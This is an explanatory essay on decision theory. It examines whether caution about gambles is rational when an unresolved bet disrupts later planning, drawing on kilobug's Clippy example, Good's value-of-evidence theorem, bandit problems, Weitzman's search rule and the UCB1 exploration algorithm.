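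Averaging works only when the gambles are many, mostly independent and none so large that it outweighs the others. If one toss settled all of Samuelson's bets at once, paying $20,000 or costing $10,000, the same woman would value it at −$2,500 and refuse. An expected utility maximizer might refuse it too, if the loss would hurt her enough. The theories differ most where the stakes are large, the choice won't be repeated and every unit of the good matters equally. Suppose a rescue service can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000 or none, and counts every life the same. Expected utility theory implies that it should gamble, because it would save 500 on average. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 250 lives, so the service should save the 400.

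## How an unresolved bet makes later planning harder

The rescue service has only one decision to make, so it doesn't matter when it learns the result. Most people who take a gamble have other decisions to make while they wait. Someone who has applied for a job abroad may have to renew her lease before she hears back, and the lease she wants depends on the answer. kilobug based a defense of caution on this problem, and it goes roughly as follows.

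1. Between taking a gamble and learning its result, you know less about your own situation than if you had taken the safe option.
2. Knowing less about your situation makes your decisions worse.
3. So a gamble has a cost that you will miss if you look only at its prizes and their probabilities.
4. Working out this cost exactly is hopelessly complicated, so it makes sense to mark down risky options in general, and to mark them down more the longer you have to wait.

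After eating the fruit, the forager walks home and finds a rival proposing to the woman he loves, with the whole tribe watching. He could challenge the rival to a fight, which is worth the risk if he is healthy, since even losing would earn him some respect. But if the fruit is poisonous, he may end up both wounded and sick, which could kill him. Had he left the fruit alone, he would know that the fight was worth the risk.

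A gamble doesn't always leave you knowing less. A farmer who insures her crop is betting that the harvest will fail, and afterwards she can better predict how much she will have to live on. The argument works only if the safe option's consequences are more predictable than the risky one's, as they are for the forager, who knows how eating roots affects him.

### Two bets and nine paperclips

kilobug makes the argument precise with an imaginary agent called Clippy, who wants only paperclips and can do any calculation instantly. Clippy has 9 paperclips, and his utility is the square root of the number he owns. We offer him a choice between 7 more paperclips for certain and a coin flip that pays 18 on heads and nothing on tails. Later we offer him a second bet, which costs 9 paperclips to enter and has a 20% chance of paying 100.

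Whether he should accept the second bet depends on how many paperclips he has by then.

| Paperclips before the second bet | Utility if he declines | Expected utility if he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (he took the sure 7) | √16 = 4 | 0.8√7 + 0.2√107 = 4.19 |
| 9 (he lost the coin flip) | √9 = 3 | 0.8√0 + 0.2√100 = 2 |
| 27 (he won the coin flip) | √27 = 5.20 | 0.8√18 + 0.2√118 = 5.57 |

He should accept with 16 or 27 paperclips and decline with 9.

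Suppose first that the coin lands before he has to answer the second offer. If he loses the flip, he declines the second bet and has a utility of 3. If he wins, he accepts it and has an expected utility of 5.57. The flip is worth (3 + 5.57)/2 = 4.28, a figure that follows from the essay's numbers but isn't stated there. The sure 7 paperclips followed by the second bet are worth 4.19, so he should take the flip.

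Now suppose we toss the coin tomorrow, but he must answer the second offer today. If he has taken the flip, he has to give one answer for both outcomes. Accepting the second bet is worth (2 + 5.57)/2 = 3.78 and declining it is worth (3 + 5.20)/2 = 4.10, so he declines. But 4.10 is less than the 4.19 he can get by taking the sure 7, so this time he should refuse the flip.

The prizes and probabilities are the same in both versions. The delay alone lowers the value of the flip from 4.28 to 4.10, because Clippy turns down a second bet that he would have wanted if he had known he had won the first. He loses 5.57 − 5.20 = 0.37 when he makes that mistake, which happens half the time, so his average loss from the delay is about 0.185.

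If the coin lands at once, Clippy should accept the flip, even if he knows that the second bet is coming. He will know whether he has won before he decides on the second bet, so he can accept it only if he has won. That gives him 4.28, compared with 4.19 if he refuses the flip. One commenter, mfb, thought Clippy should refuse, but he compared 4.19 with 3.78, which is what Clippy gets by accepting the second bet whether he has won or lost.

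The example also depends on the square root. If Clippy valued every paperclip equally, the second bet would be worth 11 paperclips on average however many he had, and he could accept it without knowing how the coin had landed. In kilobug's other illustrations, too, one loss makes the next one worse. You can lose half a litre of blood without much trouble, but losing two litres will probably kill you. A tenant who loses some money is in difficulty, and if he loses the same amount again he may lose his home.

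### Why waiting never helps

The general form of the argument doesn't need losses that compound. Suppose there are several possible situations, s₁ to sₙ, and you think they have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. You must choose an action before you find out which situation you are in. The best you can expect is

V(p) = the largest value, over all actions a, of p₁u(a, s₁) + … + pₙu(a, sₙ)

For any one action, this sum is a straight line when plotted against the probabilities. V is the height of the highest line at each point, so it bends upward wherever the best action changes. Mathematicians call such a function convex.

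Let w be the probability that Clippy has won the coin flip. Declining the second bet is worth 3 + 2.20w and accepting it is worth 2 + 3.57w. These are equal when w is about 0.73, so he should accept the second bet only if he is at least 73% sure of having won.

Because V is convex, an unresolved mixture of two prospects is never worth more than the average of what they are worth separately. Suppose a coin decides whether you face prospect p or prospect q. If you learn which before you act, you can choose the best action for each, and you expect ½V(p) + ½V(q). If you don't, one action has to serve for both. It can't do better against p than the best action for p, and it can't do better against q than the best action for q. So

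V(½p + ½q) ≤ ½V(p) + ½V(q)

and the same holds for a biased coin. This proves that an agent who maximizes expected utility never makes better decisions, on average, by having to make them before the result is in.

The two sides are equal when the same action is best in both cases, and waiting then does no harm. Clippy should accept the second bet whenever he has at least 13 paperclips, so if the unresolved flip will leave him with either 15 or 17, he can accept straight away. An unresolved bet interferes with a plan only if its possible results fall on both sides of a threshold where the best action changes.

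In the earlier example of soup and steak, the only possible mistake is fetching the wrong utensil. Suppose either dish is worth 10 with the right utensil and 6 with the wrong one. If you know what is for dinner, you get 10. If a coin flip decides the dish and you have to choose a utensil first, you get 8 on average whichever you take.

Kilobug's argument requires only a decision that you would make differently if you knew more. Some of his readers thought it was about ruin. One thought it showed that caution prevents a gambler from losing everything, and another concluded that caution is rational when there is no limit to how badly things could go. But eating steak with a spoon would not ruin anyone, and Clippy's losses are limited because it can't end up with less than nothing.

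### Thinking costs and the cost of not knowing

An open bet can also make planning more tiring. A man with a lottery ticket wonders whether to mend his front door, since he will buy a new house if he wins. He has to ask this sort of question about everything he does until the draw. With ten open bets, each of which he may win or lose, there are 1,024 possible situations to plan for. kilobug says this is the main reason he is slightly risk-averse.

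A faster thinker would have less of this problem, but would still have to choose without knowing the result. Clippy has no trouble with calculation, so all of his 0.185 comes from not knowing how the coin will land.

Economists have described the same two drawbacks. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, discuss a student who is sure of a place at school A but can get into school B only if another student doesn't want the place. Suppose she has an even chance of getting into B, and her family must choose a house near one of the schools before she finds out. She prefers B wherever they live. Attending B has a utility of 10 if the house is near B and 8 if it is near A, while attending A has a utility of 7 if the house is near A and 3 if it is near B. The expected utility is then 7.5 with a house near A and 6.5 with a house near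 B. If the family could learn which school she would attend before choosing, their expected utility would be (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5, so not knowing lowers it by 1.

Leaving the house aside, suppose she doesn't know which school would suit her. The right school is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, either is equally likely to be right, and finding out takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. If she has to rank the schools before she knows whether B is open, the effort is just worthwhile. She gets 1 if B is open and ½ if it isn't, which averages 0.75, or 0.55 after subtracting the effort. Without finding out which school suits her, she would expect 0.5. If she could first learn whether B was open, she would make the effort only when it was, and would expect ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. The gain of 0.1 is the effort she saves, on average, by not comparing the schools when B is closed.

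The two problems need different solutions, as Ergin and Sarver point out. Running the whole admissions process earlier would help the family choose a house. It wouldn't help the student comparing the schools, who needs the other student to choose first so that she knows whether the comparison matters before she makes it.

In the thread below kilobug's essay, Vaniver suggested that an agent should count the effort as part of the outcome. If a gamble pays either 0 or 100 calories, and replanning afterwards burns 50, the gamble is between −50 and 50. kilobug objected that a utility function should cover only what the agent wants for its own sake, and thought that including the effort of maximizing utility in the utility being maximized would create a loop. Vaniver answered that the calories and hours spent deciding are also part of what happens to the agent. That seems right, but estimating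 the effort also takes effort. An agent with limited time eventually has to stop estimating and guess, which is why a rule of thumb is useful.

### Economists on delayed risk

The idea is much older than kilobug's essay. Economists came to it by asking how much people should spend while their future income is uncertain. Early papers include Mossin's *A note on uncertainty and preferences in a temporal context* (1969), Dreze and Modigliani's *Consumption decisions under uncertainty* (1972), and Spence and Zeckhauser's *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (1972). *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) credits previous work with showing that if someone has to decide how much to consume while she waits for a lottery's result, the lottery's utility to her isn't its expected utility as ordinarily calculated.

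Ergin and Sarver give the example of a woman who may get a promotion some years from now. If she knew she would get it, she could spend more today by saving less or borrowing. If she doesn't know and spends more anyway, she may end up in debt.

Suppose she earns $40,000 this year and will earn either $40,000 or $120,000 next year, with equal chances. She can save or borrow without interest, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of what she spends in each year, in thousands of dollars. If she learns the result now, she spends $40,000 a year without the promotion or $80,000 a year with it, and her expected utility is 15.27. If she has to wait, she does best by spending about $50,800 this year. That leaves $29,200 for next year without the promotion and $109,200 with it, and her expected utility is 15.05. Hearing the news a year early is worth as much to her as raising a guaranteed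 two-year budget from about $113,300 to $116,600. If she could neither save nor borrow, the news wouldn't change what she spends, so it would have no value for planning her budget.

Economists call preferences between lotteries induced preferences when they come from what the person would do while waiting for the result. Machina studied them in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984). They can look irrational to someone who sees only the lotteries. The diner who avoids a coin flip between soup and steak seems to violate independence, since replacing soup with an equally good steak shouldn't make the flip any worse. Her choice makes sense to anyone who knows about the cutlery. Chew and Epstein (1989), who were building an alternative to expected utility theory, say it is recognized that the timing of a result generally matters.

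It can be hard to tell whether someone wants early news in order to plan. David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a model in which a person may want to know sooner even when she can't act on the news. Ergin and Sarver prove that a broad class of such preferences can be represented as though the person takes an action the economist doesn't observe. She might buy furniture that suits a higher income, or prepare mentally for a disappointment. So if a woman refuses a bet that takes a year to resolve, an observer can't conclude that she dislikes risk or waiting, because she may have something to arrange in the meantime.

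The economist Robin Pope divides the future at the moment when the chooser learns the outcome. She argues that expected utility theory neglects the period before that moment, when people hope, worry and find it hard to make plans. She also argues that models like that of Kreps and Porteus are inconsistent about what the chooser knows. Their axioms allow a lottery to be swapped for something equally good, even a sure thing, although only the lottery leaves its holder in doubt. Her criticism is fair against anyone who considers only the final prizes, but it is less clear that it counts against expected utility theory itself, which can also assign utilities to what happens before the prize arrives.

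### A trip or a laptop

kilobug raised the same issue in 2013, arguing that the independence axiom is false because not knowing the outcome of a lottery makes it harder to plan. He imagined preferring a trip to Ecuador to a laptop, and a laptop to a trip to Iceland. By independence, he should then prefer an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop to an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. But if both prizes are trips, he knows he will travel, so he can ask for time off work, buy a backpack and get a passport. If one prize is the laptop, he may do all that and then not travel.

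Benelliott replied that "a trip to Ecuador" isn't an outcome, because it leaves open whether the recipient has prepared. There are six outcomes, since he may receive any of the three gifts with or without having prepared. The following utilities fit the story.

| Gift | Prepared for a trip | Not prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 10 | 5 |
| Laptop | 5 | 7 |
| Iceland | 6 | 1 |

A guaranteed laptop is worth 7 to him, and a guaranteed trip to Iceland is worth 6. He does best to prepare in both lotteries. His expected value is then (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 for the lottery between Ecuador and the laptop, and (10 + 6)/2 = 8 for the lottery between the two trips. He is right to choose the lottery between the two trips, and he hasn't violated independence. Once he has prepared, Iceland is worth 6 and the laptop is worth 5, so replacing the laptop with Iceland improves the lottery.

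Later in the discussion, kilobug gave a neater example with money, in which he might receive one of two gifts. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to him but requires $100 of paperwork in advance, and driving lessons are worth $1,850 and require none. If both are certain, he prefers the trip, which is worth $1,900 after the paperwork. If he has a 50% chance of receiving the gift and must do the paperwork first, the trip is worth $1,000 − $100 = $900 and the lessons are worth $925, so he prefers the lessons. The same explanation applies, because a 50% chance of the trip now includes a 50% chance of having spent $100 for nothing. If he could wait for the result before doing the paperwork, the chance of a trip would be worth $950 and he would prefer it again.

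Kilobug objected that if every real choice has to be split up according to all the ways it might affect other choices, the number of outcomes becomes unmanageable. And if an outcome includes the memory of what else was on offer, no two lotteries ever share an outcome and the axiom can't be applied to anything. Benelliott agreed that outcomes in real life are never exactly identical, but compared the axiom to geometry, which is useful even though no desk has a perfectly straight edge. He suggested that one can usually ignore the other possibilities once the result is known, but should include any decisions made during a long wait. I think benelliott has the better argument about the axiom, and that kilobug is right that people who apply it often leave out the waiting period.

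The wait before a lottery is drawn can affect whether the Allais choices maximize expected utility. According to kilobug, a guaranteed sum is worth something extra because one can plan around it. Benelliott answered that the uncertainty in those lotteries probably lasts only a few seconds, with no decisions to make in the meantime. Suppose the draw is a week away and the chooser values every dollar equally. Today she can sign a contract that is worth $100 to her if she has $1,000 next week and costs her $10,000 if she doesn't. With L1, the certain $1,000, she signs and gets $1,100. With L2, which pays $1,090 on average and has a 1% chance of paying nothing, she expects $1,089 if she signs and $1,090 if she doesn't, so she prefers L1. With L3 or L4 she doesn't sign, and she prefers L4 because it pays $200 on average, compared with $110 for L3. She therefore makes both Allais choices while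 maximizing expected utility. But this works only because the contract's penalty is so large. If it were less than $8,900, she would sign with L2 as well and prefer it to L1. Few people answering a question about lotteries face such a contract.

### Delay or risk?

The commenter who imagined learning a lottery's result within seconds objected that kilobug had explained an aversion to uncertainty, not risk. The commenter concluded that any allowance for harder planning should depend on how long the result is unknown and how likely the agent is to face a relevant decision during that time. An allowance based only on the size of the risk would still be a bias.

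The objection is correct, and kilobug partly accommodates it by making his penalty grow with the wait. But it still limits what he can defend, because most people are cautious about bets that resolve immediately, and the planning argument gives them no reason to be. In several experiments, people were more willing to take risks when the result and the payment both came later, as Pruss's remark about immediate risks would suggest. We would expect people who were protecting their plans to be more cautious about the delayed bets. The prizes in experiments are usually too small to upset anybody's plans, so these results don't show that the argument is bad advice, but they do suggest that people's caution comes mostly from something other than protecting their plans.

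Another commenter, Drahflow, connected the argument with opportunity cost, since you can't use your stake for a better bet while the first one is open. Many gambles have this drawback, but it isn't the one that affects Clippy. He still has all 9 of his paperclips while he waits for the coin and could enter the second bet if he wanted to.

### Can one finish the calculation?

To value a bet properly, Clippy has to consider the offers he may receive before it resolves. To value those, he has to consider the offers he may receive before *they* resolve, and so on. kilobug compares this to a computer program that keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. He says he doesn't know whether the calculation has a solution.

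An agent can't know which offers are coming, but in principle he can often assign them probabilities. Suppose Clippy thinks the second bet will arrive with probability q while the coin flip is still open, and otherwise won't arrive at all. The sure 7 paperclips are worth 4 without the second bet and 4.19 with it, or 4 + 0.185q on average. The flip is worth 4.10 in either case, because he would decline the second bet. He should therefore take the flip if q is below about 53% and refuse it if q is higher. mfb had guessed that a little caution about the first bet would be a good strategy for a wide range of expectations about later ones, though he admitted this was only intuition. In this example, caution is right for slightly less than half the possible values of q.

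With a longer but finite series of offers, Clippy can start from the last decision and work backward. If the series is endless, he can still get as close to the exact answer as he likes by looking far enough ahead, provided his utilities are bounded and he gives less weight to the distant future. For example, if each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first fifty periods makes up only about half a percent of the total weight.

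Planning is still hard in practice, because Clippy may decline each offer, accept it and win, or accept it and lose, so twenty offers in a row can turn out in about 3.5 billion ways. One critic of kilobug's 2013 essay pointed out that many optimization problems are too hard to solve exactly, and that this is a reason to approximate rather than to reject the axioms. Someone who approximates can still ask how far the result is from the answer the full calculation would give.

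### When a penalty for risk works

In the fourth step of his argument, kilobug recommends an approximation: mark down risky options by an average amount that grows with the wait. To test this on Clippy, suppose he knows that the second offer will come exactly once, with a 10% chance of arriving each day until it does. The flip is worth 4.28 if the coin lands before the offer comes and 4.10 if it lands afterwards, while the sure 7 paperclips are worth 4.19 either way. Again he should take the flip only if the chance of having to answer too early is below about 53%. That chance is 52% if the coin lands after seven days and 57% if it lands after eight, so he should take the flip if he will know the result within a week.

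The correct penalty here is 0.185 multiplied by the chance that the offer comes first. For short waits it grows almost in proportion to the number of days, much as kilobug proposed. A penalty of this kind is a good approximation if relevant decisions arrive at a steady rate, acting without knowing the bet's result does about the same harm each time, and the agent's other open bets make little difference. The forager might meet these conditions if he often has to choose between fighting and running away and any strange food may leave him weak for a day.

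A flat penalty, which ignores the length of the wait, does worse. If Clippy always deducts 0.185 from a gamble, he values the flip at 4.10 even when the coin lands at once. He then takes the sure 7 paperclips and needlessly loses about 0.1 of expected utility. This error affects all bets that resolve before the agent has to decide anything, including most bets in casinos and experiments.

The planning argument also gives little reason to refuse the small favorable bets that Rabin and Bazerman think people should accept. A flip that leaves Clippy with 15 or 17 paperclips never changes his answer to the second offer, so the correct penalty is zero. The same is true of most small sums in ordinary life, since few people would sign a different lease because they might win or lose $100.

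The penalty can also count against a gamble that makes planning easier. Suppose that while Clippy is waiting for his coin, someone offers him a side bet in which he loses 9 paperclips on heads and gains 9 on tails. On its own, the side bet is a gamble with an average gain of zero. But combined with the coin, it guarantees that he will have 18 paperclips, so he can accept the second bet without worrying about how the coin lands, and his expected utility rises from 4.10 to 4.49. He should consider how the side bet affects his whole position before he penalizes it.

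A later decision can justify a risk that would otherwise be foolish. Dmytry, another commenter on the essay, imagines having $100 today and expecting a chance tomorrow to stake $110 on a 10% chance of winning $1 million. The only way to get the missing $10 is a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $100. The flip loses $45 on average, but it gives him a 5% chance of a million dollars. If tomorrow's bet requires only $100, he should refuse the flip, because losing it would leave him unable to make the bet. In both cases the flip has the same prizes and odds and resolves immediately, so any penalty based on risk and waiting time would be the same.

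Such a penalty is harder to apply to the forager's fruit, because he will learn something useful when the wait ends. By tomorrow he will know something about every tree in the grove, and if the fruit is good he can plan around it for years.

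## How an uncertain option pays by what it teaches

The planning argument covers only the new doubt that a gamble creates. Eating the fruit also settles a doubt the forager already had about whether the grove is safe. To account for both, one has to work out how much the information is worth.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1957. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. Each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so Ayer asked why she should base her bet on the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that someone who maximizes expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses,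 and will expect to do better if the evidence might change her choice.

The proof needs only the convex function V from the planning argument. Write b for your present probabilities, so that V(b) is the most utility you can expect if you act on them now. Suppose you can make a free observation before acting. It has possible results 1 to m, result k has probability qₖ, and if you see it your probabilities will change from b to bₖ. You can't expect in advance that the evidence will push your beliefs in a particular direction, so the average of your possible later beliefs is your present belief: q₁b₁ + … + qₘbₘ = b. Since V is convex,

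q₁V(b₁) + … + qₘV(bₘ) ≥ V(q₁b₁ + … + qₘbₘ) = V(b)

The left side is how well you expect to do if you look before acting, and the right side is how well you expect to do if you don't. They are equal only if the same action is best after every result you might see.

Suppose the fruit is edible with probability 0.6. Eating an edible fruit is worth 10 to the forager, eating a poisonous one is worth −20, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he has to decide now, eating is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so he leaves it. But suppose he can first watch whether monkeys eat it, and they eat 90% of edible fruits and 20% of poisonous ones. If he eats only when the monkeys do, he expects 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.8, so watching them is worth 3.8. If the monkeys ate 60% of edible fruits and 50% of poisonous ones, seeing them eat would raise the probability that the fruit is safe only to 0.64. Eating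 is worthwhile only if that probability is above two thirds, so he would leave the fruit whatever they did, and watching would be worth nothing.

Because V is convex, leaving a bet unresolved also causes a loss. Clippy loses 0.185 on average by having to answer the second offer before his coin lands, so hearing the result first would be worth that much to him. He created this uncertainty by taking the flip, and could have avoided it by taking the sure paperclips. The forager's uncertainty doesn't come from his own choice, and if he refuses to eat from the grove, he still won't know whether it is poisonous, although his ignorance won't matter tonight.

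Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the value of evidence by the plans it makes possible. Without a weather forecast, you can plan to take an umbrella or leave it at home. If you are going to see a forecast, you can also plan to do what it recommends, or the opposite. You can still follow either of your original plans by ignoring the forecast, so the best plan available can't be worse than before.

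Others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s on two manuscript pages that he never published, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell adds that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The theorem has several conditions, which Skyrms illustrates in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not change what you are observing. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier, which used it up. You must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the evidence, unlike a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. You must expect to act sensibly on your conclusion, unlike a compulsive loser who learns which option is worst in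 order to choose it. Finally, you must maximize expected utility. The woman with r(p) = p², who doesn't meet this last condition, may prefer not to hear free news.

Ye calls an observation "free" if neither making it nor its result changes how good any outcome of the later decision would be, counting money, time and lost opportunities. Eating the fruit isn't free in this sense, though watching monkeys might be. The theorem therefore shows only that what the forager learns by eating is worth at least zero. To decide whether to eat, he must still weigh that against the risk of being ill.

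The value of what he learns depends on his other options. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to someone's options makes every possible observation at least as valuable to her as before, whatever her prior beliefs, if and only if the change makes V more convex. In his example, a doctor is treating a hand that may be sprained or broken, and she can put it in a cast or do nothing. If she can also prescribe gentle exercises, which help a little with a fracture and do little harm to a sprain, some information becomes worthless to her.

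In a simplified version, suppose the right choice between a cast and nothing is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and a sprain and a break are equally likely. A test that is right 60% of the time raises her expected utility from 5 to 6. If the exercises are worth 7 in either case, she prescribes them with or without that test. A test that is right 80% of the time still helps, but adds 1 instead of 3. People who always have a tolerable compromise have less reason to find out which extreme is right.

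### Trying something more than once

The forager has to take risks to learn most of what he knows, and whether a risk is worthwhile depends on how often he can use what he learns from it. Suppose a safe option yields 5 every round. An unfamiliar option either yields 10 every round, with probability 0.4, or never yields anything, and one try reveals which.

With only one round, a risk-neutral agent refuses the unfamiliar option, because it pays 4 on average and the safe option pays 5. With two rounds, she should try it. If it pays, she stays with it and ends up with 20, and if it doesn't, she goes back to the safe option and ends up with 5. On average she gets 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11, compared with 10 if she always plays safe. She gives up 1 on average in the first round, but has a 0.4 chance of gaining 5 in the second, which is worth 2 on average. With three rounds she gains that 2 twice,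 and expects 18 instead of 15.

An agent whose utility is the square root of her total payoff needs more rounds before she will try the unfamiliar option. With two rounds, trying it is worth 0.4√20 + 0.6√5 = 3.13 to her and playing safe is worth √10 = 3.16, so she refuses. With three rounds, trying it is worth 0.4√30 + 0.6√10 = 4.09 and playing safe is worth √15 = 3.87, so she tries it too. The two agents need the following chances that the option is good before they will try it.

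| Rounds | Risk-neutral | Square root of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 41% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |

The risk-neutral agent with n rounds requires a chance of 1/(n + 1). The cautious agent always requires more, but with ten rounds the difference is only about two percentage points. A person's attitude to risk matters much less if she can repeatedly use what she learns.

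The result depends on whether she can pool the payoffs. If she has to eat each round's food in that round, her utility is the sum of the square roots of the payoffs. She then refuses the unfamiliar option even with three rounds, where trying it gives an expected utility of 6.48 against 6.71 for the familiar one. She first tries it with four rounds (9.09 against 8.94), because a full meal later doesn't fully make up for going hungry now.

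The same calculation can include the harm of planning in ignorance. Suppose the risk-neutral agent doesn't learn how her first try went until the end of the round, and in the meantime her doubt spoils other plans worth 2. With two rounds she should now refuse the uncertain option, since 11 − 2 is less than 10. With three she should still try it, since 18 − 2 is more than 15, because she loses the 2 only once but can use what she learned in every later round.

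Choices like these are called bandit problems, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the general version, an agent chooses among many machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs, and each play yields both a payoff and some information about the arm. The best strategy seems to depend on everything she might learn about every arm, so working it out soon becomes very laborious. John Gittins showed in 1979 that if the arms are independent and the agent discounts later rounds at a constant rate, the best strategy is to calculate a number for each arm separately and always play the arm with the highest number.

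An arm's Gittins index is the sure payment per round that would be as good as playing the arm with the freedom to stop. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so that a sure payment of g per round is worth 10g in total. The unfamiliar option has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it is worth 100 in total. If it isn't good, she gets nothing this round and then takes the sure payment, which is worth 9g because it starts a round later. Trying the unfamiliar option first is as good as taking the sure payment from the start when 10g = 40 + 0.6 × 9g, so g is about 8.7. This is more than the safe option's 5, so she should try the unfamiliar option, although it pays only 4 on average. If each round counted for only half as much as the one before, the unfamiliar option's index would be about 5.7. If only the present round mattered, its index would be 4 and she should refuse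 it.

### Opening the riskier box first

In a bandit problem, an agent can collect from the same arm repeatedly. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) instead deals with a search for one thing to keep, such as a house or a job. For example, a searcher might face two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. The first certainly contains a prize worth 6. The second contains a prize worth 20 with probability 0.25 and is otherwise empty. The searcher may open one or both, but keeps only the better prize.

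Weitzman's rule gives each box an index, which is the value z of a prize in hand that would make you indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Opening the box helps only if it contains something worth more than z, and the index is the z at which the average gain equals the cost of opening. For the first box, 6 − z = 1, so the index is 5. For the second, 0.25 × (20 − z) = 1, so the index is 16. The rule is to open the box with the highest index first and to stop when the best prize you have found is worth more than the index of every remaining box.

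You should therefore start with the second box, although it is riskier and contains only 5 on average. If you find the 20, you stop and have 19 after the cost of opening the box. If you don't, you open the other box and end up with 6 − 2 = 4. The average is 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 4 = 7.75. If you start with the sure 6, you should still open the second box, since its index of 16 is higher than 6, which gives an average of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 − 2 = 7.50. Starting with the risky box is better because a quarter of the time it saves you the cost of opening the other one.

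The index depends on how good the box might be. The box's bad outcomes matter only through their probability, because you can leave an empty box and take something else. A box with a 10% chance of a prize worth 50 has the same average of 5 and an index of 40. Someone with square-root utility should also start with the risky box, which gives her an expected utility of 2.59, compared with 2.56 for opening the sure one first and then the other. In either order, she ends up with at least 4. This changes if the riskier box can do harm that she can't escape by closing it.

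### Whether cautious people explore less

In the repeated choice, the more risk-averse agent was slower to experiment. But information also reduces risk, which gives risk-averse people a reason to want it, so this result may not hold generally.

Suppose someone with no savings can have $4 for certain or a gamble that pays $10 or nothing, with equal chances. Before she chooses, she can pay an adviser who knows how the gamble will turn out. The most she would pay depends on her utility function.

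| Utility of x dollars | Choice without the adviser | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| x | the gamble | $2.00 |
| √x | the sure $4 | $2.44 |
| log x | the sure $4 | $2.00 |
| −1/x | the sure $4 | $1.39 |

The fee in the table first rises and then falls as people become more risk-averse. Without the adviser, the risk-neutral person would gamble, so half the time he saves her from getting nothing and she takes the $4 instead. The others would take the $4, so half the time he gains them another $6, which is more than the $4 she gains. But they pay the fee whatever he says. If he tells them to take the $4, they have paid for nothing, and the most cautious people mind this the most. Whitmeyer finds more generally that making an agent more or less risk-averse has no consistent effect on how much she values information.

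Findings on bandit problems are also mixed. Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, report that Chancelier, De Lara and De Palma concluded in 2009 that more risk-averse people are less willing to try a risky arm. Novák and Willems show that this conclusion depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

In their model, the safe arm pays an amount s at random moments, once per unit of time on average. The risky arm may be good or bad. If it is good, it pays h at random moments, λ times per unit of time on average, and if it is bad it never pays. A single payment proves that the arm is good, and the longer the agent waits without one, the less likely this becomes. She discounts the future at a rate r, and she should give up when the probability that the arm is good falls to

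p* = (r/λ)u(s) / [(r/λ + 1)(λu(h) − u(s)) + (r/λ)u(s)]

When h is larger than s, a more risk-averse agent has a higher p* and gives up sooner. When h is smaller, she has a lower p* and perseveres for longer. When they are equal, her attitude to risk makes no difference.

For example, suppose that, on average, the safe arm makes one payment of 4 a year, a good risky arm makes three payments of 2 a year, and r is 0.3. A risk-neutral agent gives up on the risky arm when the probability that it is good falls to 15%, and an agent with square-root utility gives up at 7.5%. If both start at 50% and see no payments, the risk-neutral agent tries the risky arm for about seven months and the square-root agent for about ten. If a good risky arm instead makes three payments of 16 every four years, the risk-neutral agent gives up at 12.5% and the square-root agent at 36%.

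Novák and Willems explain the surprising case partly by the value of learning. If payments come often, the agent soon finds out what kind of arm she has, so trying it removes a risk from her future. *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (Keller, Novák and Willems, 2019), the published version, gives this as the reason for the result. But their formula suggests a simpler one. A payment of 2 is worth half as much as a payment of 4 to the risk-neutral agent and 71% as much to the cautious one, so a good risky arm compares better with the safe arm for the cautious agent. Even if neither agent cared about the future, and learning therefore had no value, the cautious agent would be keener on the risky arm. She would choose it if it had at least a 47% chance of being good, while the risk-neutral agent would need at least a 67% chance.

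Their model also applies the utility function to each payment separately. A cautious agent then prefers many small payments to a few large ones, but has no extra aversion to the risk of receiving no payments at all. The agent with square-root utility over her total payoff does have that aversion, which is why she was slower to try the unfamiliar option.

This makes one of their applications less convincing. They suggest that cautious people may be more willing to start a business because doing so teaches them whether they have any talent for it. This could explain why studies of risk aversion and entrepreneurship disagree. In their model, though, this would require a successful business to pay smaller amounts than a job, and to pay them more often. Their more widely useful warning is that when people can learn from what they try, researchers can't tell how risk-averse they are by counting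 how often they choose the risky option.

### Optimism as a rule for exploring

In more complicated problems, the best strategy is usually too hard to calculate, so designers of learning programs use simpler rules. A common one is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating each option as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. The agent benefits from choosing an option that really is that good, and if the option turns out to be worse, the results lower the estimate and the agent moves on to another.

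The best-known version, an algorithm called UCB1, adds a bonus of √(2 log t / n) to an option's average payoff so far, where t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. (The logarithm is natural, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.) Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and option B has averaged 0.5 over four. A's score is 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and B's is 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the agent tries B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the agent returns to A after trying B about 58 times in total.

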